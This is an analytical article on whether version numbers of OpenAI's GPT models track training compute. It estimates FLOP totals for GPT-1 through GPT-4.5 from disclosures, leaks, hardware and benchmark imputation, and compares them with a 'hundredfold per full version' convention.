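# Do AI model version numbers track training compute?

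## The hundredfold convention and how training compute is estimated

AI companies release large language models under numbered names, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These programs learn to predict and write text from huge amounts of it. A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 2.1e25 FLOP means 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

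Many people in AI read the version number as a rough measure of this total. On their reading, a full step such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 means about a hundred times more training compute, and a half step such as GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 means about ten times more. As a formula, this hundredfold convention is

new compute ÷ old compute = 100^d

where d is the difference between the two version numbers. A step of 1 gives 100, a step of 0.5 gives 10, and a step of 0.1 gives about 1.6. The formula also runs backwards. Take the base-10 logarithm of a compute ratio, halve it, and the result is the version step that the ratio would justify. Three times more compute would justify a step of about 0.24.

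OpenAI staff said in a recorded conversation about the making of GPT-4.5 that the team had loosely treated each major GPT number "as a 100x increment", according to Lockwood's partial transcript in *GPT 4.5*. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that GPT-4.5 "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". That fits the half step in the version number, since a tenfold increase is half of a hundredfold one on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, puts the historical increase at around 100 times per GPT generation, with GPT-5 as the exception, in a note to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

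No developer has published the rule as a policy. The OpenAI remark was casual, and it is unclear from the transcript exactly what grows a hundredfold. Karpathy was talking about one phase of training, while Epoch was talking about the whole final training run. This difference hardly matters for older models but can matter for newer ones.

### What counts as training

Pre-training comes first and has usually been by far the largest phase. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in text and other data. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, partly by training it to imitate good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Since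 about September 2024, post-training has often included reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers.

Before reasoning training, according to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, so it made no practical difference whether one counted pre-training alone or both. Reasoning training changed the proportions only a little at first. In a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company's early reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and their relatives) needed an additional 1% to 30% of their base models' compute. Under the formula, even 30% more compute adds only 0.06 to the version number. But one estimate that Epoch cites has this kind of post-training growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at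 1% of the total would be as large as pre-training after eight months.

Several releases can share one base model. For example, OpenAI released a series of updates and special-purpose versions of GPT-4o. Epoch does not count such variants as separate large training runs, and it records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in a separate column. A company can therefore give a product a new version number without any new pre-training. The hundredfold convention, read literally, would then overestimate the compute used.

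Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, relative to a fixed earlier method. If a new training recipe reaches the same result with a quarter of the arithmetic, a run of 1e25 FLOP with that recipe counts as 4e25 FLOP of effective compute. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, assumes that such gains come to a factor of four per year. Version numbers could therefore track effective compute well even if they track raw compute poorly. The hundredfold convention usually refers to raw compute, which outside estimates can test most directly.

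Comparisons of compute almost always use a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same distance. On a linear scale with GPT-4 at one metre, GPT-3 would sit about a centimetre and a half from zero, and a model trained with a hundredth of GPT-3's compute would be too close to zero to see. The hundredfold rule also multiplies compute at each version step, so equal steps are equal distances on a log scale. Errors in the estimates are factors too. An analyst who is unsure how many chips a company used will be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, not by a fixed number of FLOP.

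### Counting from the model and from the machines

Some developers publish a model's total training compute. Inflection AI, for example, reported 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2. OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4 secret and revealed little about GPT-4.5, so outsiders have to estimate the compute for both from whatever other information they can find.

One way is to count the operations that the model's design requires. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. To learn from the token, the training program then runs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Together that makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

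training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the database's methods, adds a factor to this formula for the number of times the model goes through the same data. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a developer can reach a given increase in compute in several ways. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* gives the example of a tenfold increase from five times the parameters and twice the data, and states that neither number comes from OpenAI.

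The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts utilisation at around 30% to 50% for large runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model for which OpenAI disclosed about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At a peak speed of 1.25e14 operations per second and 30% utilisation, the estimate is 8.1e21 FLOP. When Epoch has enough information for both methods, it prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

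For GPT-4 both calculations are possible, and tmychow does both. The reported design has 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens:

6 × 2.8e11 × 1.3e13 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The reported hardware is 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 3.12e14 operations per second, running for about 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 33% utilisation:

25,000 × 3.12e14 × 0.33 × 7.8e6 ≈ 2.0e25 FLOP

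Epoch's own figure, 2.1e25, lies between the two.

The first calculation counts only active parameters because GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of parameters. According to leaked details in The Decoder (2023), the model has about 1.8 trillion parameters in all, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which handle any given token. Two experts plus some 55 billion shared parameters make roughly 280 billion active parameters. Using the full 1.8 trillion in the formula would give 1.4e26 FLOP, more than six times too much, and would add 0.4 to GPT-4's implied version number. The count of 13 trillion tokens already includes repeated passes over the same text, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by the number of passes.

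All of these inputs come from leaks. Patel and Wong (2023) published them in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* on 10 July 2023 for paying subscribers of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, and said only that the information came "from many sources". Within a day the details were on Twitter and Pastebin. An earlier rumour, from the programmer George Hotz, was that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, a different design with nearly the same total. The figure recalled in Interconnects is about 200 billion active parameters, not 280 billion, which would lower the estimate to 1.6e25.

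The close match between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the parameter count, token count, number of chips and number of days all come from the same leak, which also included a total of about 2.15e25. Whoever compiled it may have measured some of these figures and derived the others. The match does show that the leak is internally consistent, and invented figures could easily have been inconsistent.

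A somewhat more independent check comes from Inflection. According to Epoch AI, Inflection reported that its later model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. With GPT-4 at 2.1e25 that would be 8.4e24, slightly less than Inflection-2 had used, although Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of tests. Epoch found this implausible and entered 1.0e25 for both. If Inflection-2.5 did use at least 1.0e25 and the 40% is right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5e25. This is close enough to the other figures to be reassuring, although nobody outside knows how Inflection arrived at its percentage. (It also happens to be a half step in version number with roughly no increase in compute, if Epoch's assumption holds.)

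tmychow offers another argument for the GPT-4 figure, which is no use for present purposes. It takes GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP and multiplies by 100, on the grounds that each GPT generation uses a hundred times more compute than the last. An estimate made that way agrees with the hundredfold convention whatever OpenAI actually did. Patel and Wong's statement that OpenAI "wanted to scale 100x" from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is more useful, but it concerns the aim and not the result.

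If utilisation is the only unknown, the direct methods have a small error. Raising the assumed utilisation from 30% to 50% raises the estimate for GPT-4 from 1.8e25 to 3.0e25, a difference of 0.11 of a version number. Unknown chip counts and durations cause much larger errors. Epoch AI gives each entry in the database one of three labels, each standing for a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way (about 0.24 of a version number), "Likely" within a factor of 10 (about 0.5), and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31 (about 0.75).

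The document uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" entry because the estimate rests on secondhand reporting. Taken literally, the label means the true figure could be anywhere from about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. That range is probably wider than necessary, since the leaked details are consistent with each other, but OpenAI has confirmed very few of them.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database documentation listed no revisions in 2026 as of May. Its latest entry, from 22 July 2025, extended the documentation from notable models to all the models that Epoch records. The dataset itself is still growing, and a copy on DataHub, updated on 19 March 2026, lists about 21,000 entries, with separate fields for post-training compute and for the method behind each estimate. Epoch still cautions on the database's page that some numbers rest on partial hardware information, test scores or leaks. Its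 list of models above 1e25 FLOP, the source of the 2.1e25 FLOP estimate for GPT-4, covers releases up to about the middle of 2025.

### Inferring compute from test scores

For many models there is no leak to work from, so Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation, which estimates a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. The figures for Claude 3 Opus (1.6e25), GPT-4o (3.8e25) and GPT-4.5 (6.4e25) were all estimated this way.

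To check the method, Epoch took models whose training compute it knew, hid that figure, and estimated it from their scores. Some estimates were very close, such as 3.4e24 FLOP for Qwen-2, which had used 3.0e24. The worst was for DeepSeek-v2, at 4.6e24 against a true 1.0e24. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

The table below shows how errors of that size affect a comparison between a model whose compute is known and one whose compute is imputed.

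| Version step | Compute ratio under the rule | Apparent ratio, error of 2.2 | Apparent ratio, error of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 to 3.5 | 0.3 to 8 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 5.5 | 0.5 to 13 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 to 22 | 2 to 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 45 to 220 | 20 to 500 |

Even an average error can hide a step of 0.1 or make it look like a decrease. A half step, which is a tenfold increase, would still be visible with an average error, but an error at the edge of the interval could make it look like a doubling. A full step, which is a hundredfold increase, would be visible in either case. If both models have imputed figures, and the two errors are as large as a factor of 5.0 and point in opposite directions, a half step can be hidden, while a full step would still appear as a fourfold increase.

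The interval rests on only seven comparisons, all on models whose developers had published their designs. The largest of these models used 3.8e25 FLOP. Epoch's imputed figure for GPT-4.5 is higher, in a range where the S-shaped curves flatten and a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

Two methods can also give very different estimates for the same model, as they do for GPT-4.5. Its imputed 6.4e25 FLOP is three times GPT-4's total. For its cost estimate, however, Epoch AI worked from the hardware because it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about FLOP. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. At roughly 1e15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that gives 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4. (Pairing the low values together and the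 high values together makes the range somewhat too wide.) The tenfold increase that the rule predicts falls inside the hardware range and within a factor of 5.0 of the imputed figure, so neither estimate rules it out.

Imputation also tends to overestimate compute for newer models, because training methods improve. A 2025 model may reach a given score with much less compute than a 2024 model needed, but a curve fitted to the older models would give it the larger figure. Epoch tried to limit this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, because the result would probably have been too high. It also leaves out reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering. An imputed figure therefore lies somewhere between raw compute and effective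 compute.

Imputed figures also cannot show whether compute drives scores. Epoch AI calculated them from the models' test scores, using a curve that relates scores to compute, so plotting the scores against these figures would reproduce that curve. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these models from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and the database has a field for filtering them out.

The same problem affects tests of the hundredfold convention. If a company picks version numbers by how capable its models seem, higher numbers will go with higher scores, and therefore with higher compute imputed from those scores, even if the company used the same amount of compute to train every model. Evidence from chips, parameters and data does not have this flaw, so it deserves more weight where it is available.

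### What the total leaves out

Training compute, as Epoch AI and most others use the term, covers only the final training run. Developers also spend heavily on experiments, failed runs and trial runs that prepare for the final one. In Lockwood's transcript, OpenAI staff mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5. Epoch used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. Even at the top of Epoch's ranges for cluster size, run length and chip price, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $1.2 billion.

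This omission matters for the hundredfold convention only if the proportion of compute used for experiments changes. If experiments always took four times as much compute as the final run, the ratio between two generations would be the same whether or not experiments were counted. If experiments grow faster than final runs, the total compute used for a generation could grow a hundredfold while the compute used for the final run grew by less.

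Another omission is the compute used to train other models that generated some of the training data. Epoch AI leaves open whether a smaller model's total should include this compute when a larger model generated its data. If a hypothetical model trained with 2e25 FLOP learned from the output of a model trained with ten times as much compute, counting both would raise its total elevenfold, or slightly more than a half step. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists data generated by smaller models among GPT-4.5's training material, so counting those models' training compute would probably add only a modest amount.

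The number formats used in training have also changed. A chip can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and it performs more operations per second on the shorter, less precise formats. Epoch counts every operation as one FLOP whatever the format. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a company that switches to 8-bit training can double its FLOP count on the same chips in the same time, without necessarily getting twice the learning. That doubling adds 0.15 to the version number, more than a 0.1 step. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses 16-bit speeds throughout to compare new data centres fairly with GPT-4's training run.

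## GPT-1 to GPT-4: the steps that set the pattern

The hundredfold convention generalises from the three full steps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released from June 2018 to March 2023. OpenAI published the training compute of only two of these models. It gave a total of 0.96 petaflop-days for GPT-1 when it announced the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported about 3,640 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. The other figures below are outside estimates, and those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models*.

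| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Confidence | Ratio to the model before | Ratio under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 8.3e19 | OpenAI | High | – | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9e21 | Outside estimate | Within a factor of about 3 | 23 | 100 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | OpenAI | High | 165 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6e24 | Epoch AI | "Speculative" | 8.2 | 10 |
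| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Epoch AI | "Speculative" | 8.1 (67 from GPT-3) | 10 (100 from GPT-3) |

Training compute grew by an estimated factor of 67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the step that people cite most often. Under the formula, that would justify a version step of 0.91. *Compute-intensive models* labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative" but gives it a 90% range of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, which is much narrower than the label implies. That range puts the ratio to GPT-3 between 26 and 140, so a hundredfold increase is still possible.

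The ratio of 23 between GPT-1 and GPT-2 is far from 100. It looks much better in charts that give GPT-1 about 1.8e19 FLOP, a figure usually attributed to Epoch's database, because the ratio is then 106. But OpenAI's own total is more than four times higher, and OpenAI published the arithmetic behind it: eight graphics chips with a peak speed of 1.2e13 operations per second, running for 30 days at 33% utilisation. Counting operations gives nearly the same answer. GPT-1 has 117 million parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 5 gigabytes of text, which is roughly a billion tokens, with 100 passes over the data:

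6 × 1.17e8 × 1e9 × 100 ≈ 7e19 FLOP

The higher figure is therefore probably right, and the neat hundredfold step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 probably comes from an underestimate of GPT-1.

GPT-2's training compute is harder to estimate because OpenAI did not release the total with the model. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says the run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour. At a peak speed of 1.23e14 operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 7e20 FLOP. However, $8 an hour was Google's list price for a board of four such chips, so the 32 "chips" may have been boards, which would make the total 2.9e21 FLOP.

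Estimating compute by counting operations leaves a similar gap. A commenter on *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast written shortly before GPT-4 came out, noted that Epoch's dataset used a guess of 100 passes over 3 billion tokens for GPT-2. With 1.5 billion parameters, that is 2.7e21 FLOP. The forecast itself used a figure of 15 billion tokens for the dataset, and a single pass over those would take only 1.4e20 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with even the lower hardware figure. The usual estimate of 1.9e21 FLOP is a reasonable choice within a range of about 7e20 to 2.9e21. Across that range, GPT-2 used 9 to 35 times as much compute as GPT-1, and GPT-3 used 110 to 440 times as much as GPT-2.

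Comparing GPT-1 with GPT-3 removes this uncertainty, since OpenAI reported both totals. GPT-3 used about 3,800 times as much compute as GPT-1, while two hundredfold steps would have given 10,000. The average is 62 times per step, close to the 67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By the best figures available, training compute therefore grew 60 to 70 times with each of OpenAI's early generations, which becomes "a hundredfold" when rounded up to the nearest power of ten.

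### What grew at each step

Similar ratios hide quite different ways of spending the compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed, counting repeats | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | About 100 billion | 8 graphics chips | 30 days |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | About 300 billion (a guess) | 32 TPU v3 chips or boards | 7 days |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | Nvidia V100s, number unpublished | Unpublished |
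| GPT-4 | 280 billion active (leaked) | 13 trillion (leaked) | 25,000 Nvidia A100s (leaked) | 90 to 100 days (leaked) |

OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with over ten times the parameters and over ten times the data. Multiplying the two suggests a hundredfold increase in compute, which may be another reason people remember the step that way. But the formula counts tokens processed, not tokens collected, and OpenAI went through GPT-1's small collection of books 100 times. If it made fewer passes over GPT-2's larger dataset, compute grew by less than the product of the two factors.

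Nearly all the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was in the model's size. Parameters rose 117-fold, while the number of tokens processed hardly changed, if the guess for GPT-2 is right. According to *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided, and had to split the model across many chips because it was too big for the memory of any one of them. At 30% of the V100's peak speed, the reported training compute works out at about 97,000 chip-days, or roughly 3,200 chips for a month. GPT-1 had taken 240 chip-days on slower chips.

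If the leaked details are right, the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came mostly from more tokens rather than more parameters. Tokens processed grew 43-fold, while active parameters grew only 1.6-fold and total parameters about tenfold. Multiplying the growth in tokens by the growth in active parameters gives a 69-fold increase in compute, which matches the ratio from Epoch's figure. GPT-4's training run took over two million chip-days.

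OpenAI disclosed less as the training runs grew. It published the whole compute calculation for GPT-1, the model's size and a description of the data for GPT-2, and the parameters, tokens and total compute for GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, who complained that OpenAI was proudly "disclosing *nothing*" about the contents of the training set. As a result, OpenAI's own evidence is weakest for the full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which did the most to spread the convention.

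### Why the runs were so far apart

In its GPT-1 announcement, OpenAI noted that it had used a single machine and a few thousand books, and concluded that there was a lot of room to improve by "the well-validated approach of more compute and data". At that point this was a hunch supported by experience. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, turned it into a set of formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. When they chose the model size well for each budget, loss fell as a power of compute:

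loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

The exponent is small, so improvements take large multiples of compute. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%, a tenfold increase by 11%, and a hundredfold increase by 21%. A lab that trained a new flagship for every doubling would pay for many models, each barely better than the last. If it waited until it could afford a run dozens of times larger, it would get a visible improvement, and it could meanwhile build the cluster, gather data and test ideas on small models.

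The same regularity made a large jump less risky. If loss follows a smooth curve across many small runs, researchers can extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger run before paying for it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, predicting its final loss on a set of internal code from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. If GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, the smallest of those models used about 2e21 each, roughly as much as GPT-2. OpenAI also used models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve a subset of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. It reported that some other capabilities remained hard to predict.

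The scaling laws also help explain why growth shifted from parameters toward data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. Under their formula, 100 times the compute calls for about 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and data should grow equally, by ten times each for the same increase in compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which outperformed the much larger GPT-3. By this standard, GPT-3 had far too little data for its size, with fewer than two tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. GPT-4 had about 46 tokens per active parameter.

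These papers can't explain the early steps, because OpenAI had released GPT-1 and GPT-2 before the first paper appeared in January 2020. The explanation fits GPT-3 and GPT-4 well. Patel and Wong report that OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to be 100 times larger than GPT-3. If that is true, the company chose a target ratio for the training run and then gave the resulting model the next whole number. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI chose the name "GPT-4" first and then worked out how much compute it required.

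### GPT-3.5, a test run that received a number

OpenAI seems to have first used the name GPT-3.5 publicly at the end of November 2022, when it released text-davinci-003 and, two days later, ChatGPT. Its documentation also applied the name retroactively to text-davinci-002, which developers had been using since March as a version of GPT-3.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division. It said it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier "as a first 'test run' of the system". OpenAI fixed some bugs that the test exposed and credited this work for the unusual stability of the GPT-4 run.

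OpenAI does not appear to have named a compute target for GPT-3.5. There are practical reasons to make a rehearsal about a tenth the size of the real run. It has to be large enough to reveal faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together, yet cheap enough that a failure is tolerable. If OpenAI was planning a run about a hundred times larger than GPT-3, a rehearsal at a tenth of that scale would fall halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The ".5" may have meant only "between 3 and 4". OpenAI probably did not design the tenfold half step, and people noticed it afterwards, though no public information rules out a plan.

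It is also uncertain whether the increase was tenfold. Epoch estimates that GPT-3.5 used 8.2 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that GPT-4 used 8.1 times as much as GPT-3.5. But the GPT-3.5 entry in *Compute-intensive models* has no dataset size or chip count, only a note that the model may have 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. If so, the compute estimate implies about 2.5 trillion training tokens, and the whole increase over GPT-3 came from data. Epoch labels the estimate "Speculative", meaning the true figure could be anywhere from 8e22 FLOP, which is less than GPT-3 used, to 8e25 FLOP, which is almost four times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

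### A small sample, and a rising trend

Three full steps from one company are weak evidence for a rule. Treating the steps as independent and averaging the logarithms of their ratios gives a typical ratio of 63, with a 90% interval from about 12 to 340. The steps aren't fully independent, because an error in GPT-2's figure would raise one ratio and lower the other. The data are consistent with a typical ratio of 100, but also with 20 or 300.

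Estimates of growth in training compute can be misleading when they are based on small samples. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compared two earlier analyses. One used 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. The other added seven later models and found a doubling time of over two years between 2018 and 2020. Using 123 systems, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, or about ten months for the largest models alone. They attributed the disagreement to small samples and to the assumption that all the systems followed a single trend.

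Another problem for the convention is that if everyone's training runs grow every year, any company that waits long enough between numbered releases will show a large compute ratio at each step. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimates that training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to May 2024. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. The table below shows the yearly growth that each GPT step implies, measured between release dates.

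| Step | Years between releases | Compute ratio | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 0.7 | 23 | 100 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 1.3 | 165 | 53 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.8 | 67 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.1 | About 1,400 |

The absurd figure for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 comes from the long delay between training GPT-3.5 and announcing it under that name. The more important figure is for GPT-3 to GPT-4, when OpenAI's training compute grew 4.5 times a year, the same rate as the field's. The general trend and the two release dates would have been enough to predict a compute ratio of about 50 to 90, without any rule about version numbers.

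Time explains the two earlier steps much less well, because OpenAI's language models grew far faster than the field during them. This was possible because GPT-1 was tiny by the standards of its day. One analysis that Sevilla and colleagues discuss found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. GPT-1, released a year after AlphaGo Zero, used about 2,500 times less compute than that program. Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, OpenAI was largely catching up with what a big company could already afford to spend on a single training run, and that kind of growth ends once the gap is closed.

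One pattern in these numbers favours a rule based on ratios over one based on time. Compute grew 66-fold per year between GPT-1 and GPT-3 and 4.5-fold per year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the average ratio per version step was nearly the same, at 62 and 67. As growth slowed, OpenAI waited longer before using the next whole number. We would expect this if the company saved each number for a jump of a certain size, but with so few steps it could also be a coincidence.

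Keeping to such a ratio gets harder as training runs get larger. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, said that a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. He thought one every three years might be feasible, but capacity would still need to grow about fivefold each year.

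## GPT-4.5: a half step named for its compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Chen on launch day why the model wasn't GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI tries to keep its names in line with past trends. He said the company can predict the gains from an order of magnitude of improvement in compute and efficiency, "like going from 3 to 3.5", and that the new model matched what a GPT-4.5 should be. He later placed it at "that next order of magnitude".

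So by 2025 a senior person at OpenAI regarded a half step as a tenfold increase in training compute, even though the tenfold gap at GPT-3.5 was probably unplanned. Chen also said that the new model performed as OpenAI had projected from all the models it had trained before. A tenfold run that had gone badly might have received a different name or not been released.

OpenAI staff described each major GPT number as a 100x increment in a conversation that the AI analyst Alan D. Thompson's timeline dates to 11 April 2025. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) lists the speakers as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and three of his staff: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency.

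### Raw or effective compute

Chen's sentence could mean that training compute grew tenfold, with efficiency gains on top. It could also mean that compute growth and efficiency gains together came to a factor of ten, which is a tenfold increase in effective compute.

The staff's account of their goal fits the second reading better. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-written notes on the conversation, gives the project's aim as a model 10 times smarter than GPT-4. This makes sense if "10 times smarter" means ten times the effective compute. It can't refer to loss, which falls by only about 11% with ten times the compute.

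Other remarks, such as Karpathy's about pre-training compute, sound more like they refer to raw compute. Tootoonchian, who works on the hardware, said in the conversation that the team needed more compute than any one cluster could supply. He also described the aim as a tenfold jump.

OpenAI probably meant effective compute, but raw compute must have supplied most of the increase. At the fourfold yearly gain that tmychow assumes, better methods would have raised effective compute 16-fold in the roughly two years between the models. If OpenAI had counted a gain of that size, it could have reached "10 times GPT-4" with less raw compute than GPT-4 used, but by every estimate it used more. If it instead used ten times the raw compute and also gained 16-fold from methods, effective compute grew 160-fold, and the model deserved the name GPT-5.

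The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted only improvements to pre-training, and that these were modest. Many of the field's gains in that period came from other sources. tmychow credits the progress of mid-2024 models such as GPT-4o to better data late in training, and to post-training on synthetic examples and on feedback from people and other models. These gains wouldn't show up in OpenAI's projections of pre-training loss.

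### How large the training run was

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute range from 3 to 27 times GPT-4's.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to GPT-4 | Step under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores (Epoch AI) | 6.4e25 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Karpathy's "10X", pre-training only | 2.1e26 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days | 3.1e26 | 15 | 0.59 |
| Full hardware range, from Epoch AI's chip counts and durations | 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 | 6 to 27 | 0.39 to 0.72 |

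The third row is the source of a figure of about 3e26 that often comes up in online discussions of the model:

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

It combines Epoch's highest estimate of the number of chips with its lowest estimate of the run's duration. Epoch bases the number of chips on a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, using satellite images and another group's estimate. Epoch thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The OpenAI staff's account also puts the start in the spring of 2024, since they said they had begun the project about two years before the April 2025 conversation and worked on it for about a year before training started.

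The estimate from test scores, 6.4e25 FLOP, is the outlier and is hard to reconcile with the hardware. Even at the low end of both of Epoch's ranges, 40,000 H100s running for 90 days, OpenAI would have had to run the chips at about 21% utilisation to use so little compute, compared with a leaked 33% for GPT-4. That is possible, since Deciphr AI quotes the staff on "quite significant" failure rates early in the run, but it also requires the chip count and training time to be at their minimums. A tenfold increase over GPT-4's compute, at 40% utilisation, needs about 68,000 chips for 90 days or 37,000 for 165 days, both of which are close to or inside Epoch's ranges.

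Epoch doesn't seem to rely much on the lower figure either. In the same table, its note on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models, and it puts Grok-3 at 4.6e26 FLOP. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI uses $200 million as a round figure for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and in a note it expects the cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on training Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, those two budgets buy 1.4e26 and 3.6e26 FLOP, or 7 and 17 times GPT-4. (These aren't independent checks, because Epoch probably had its own hardware estimates in mind when it wrote them.)

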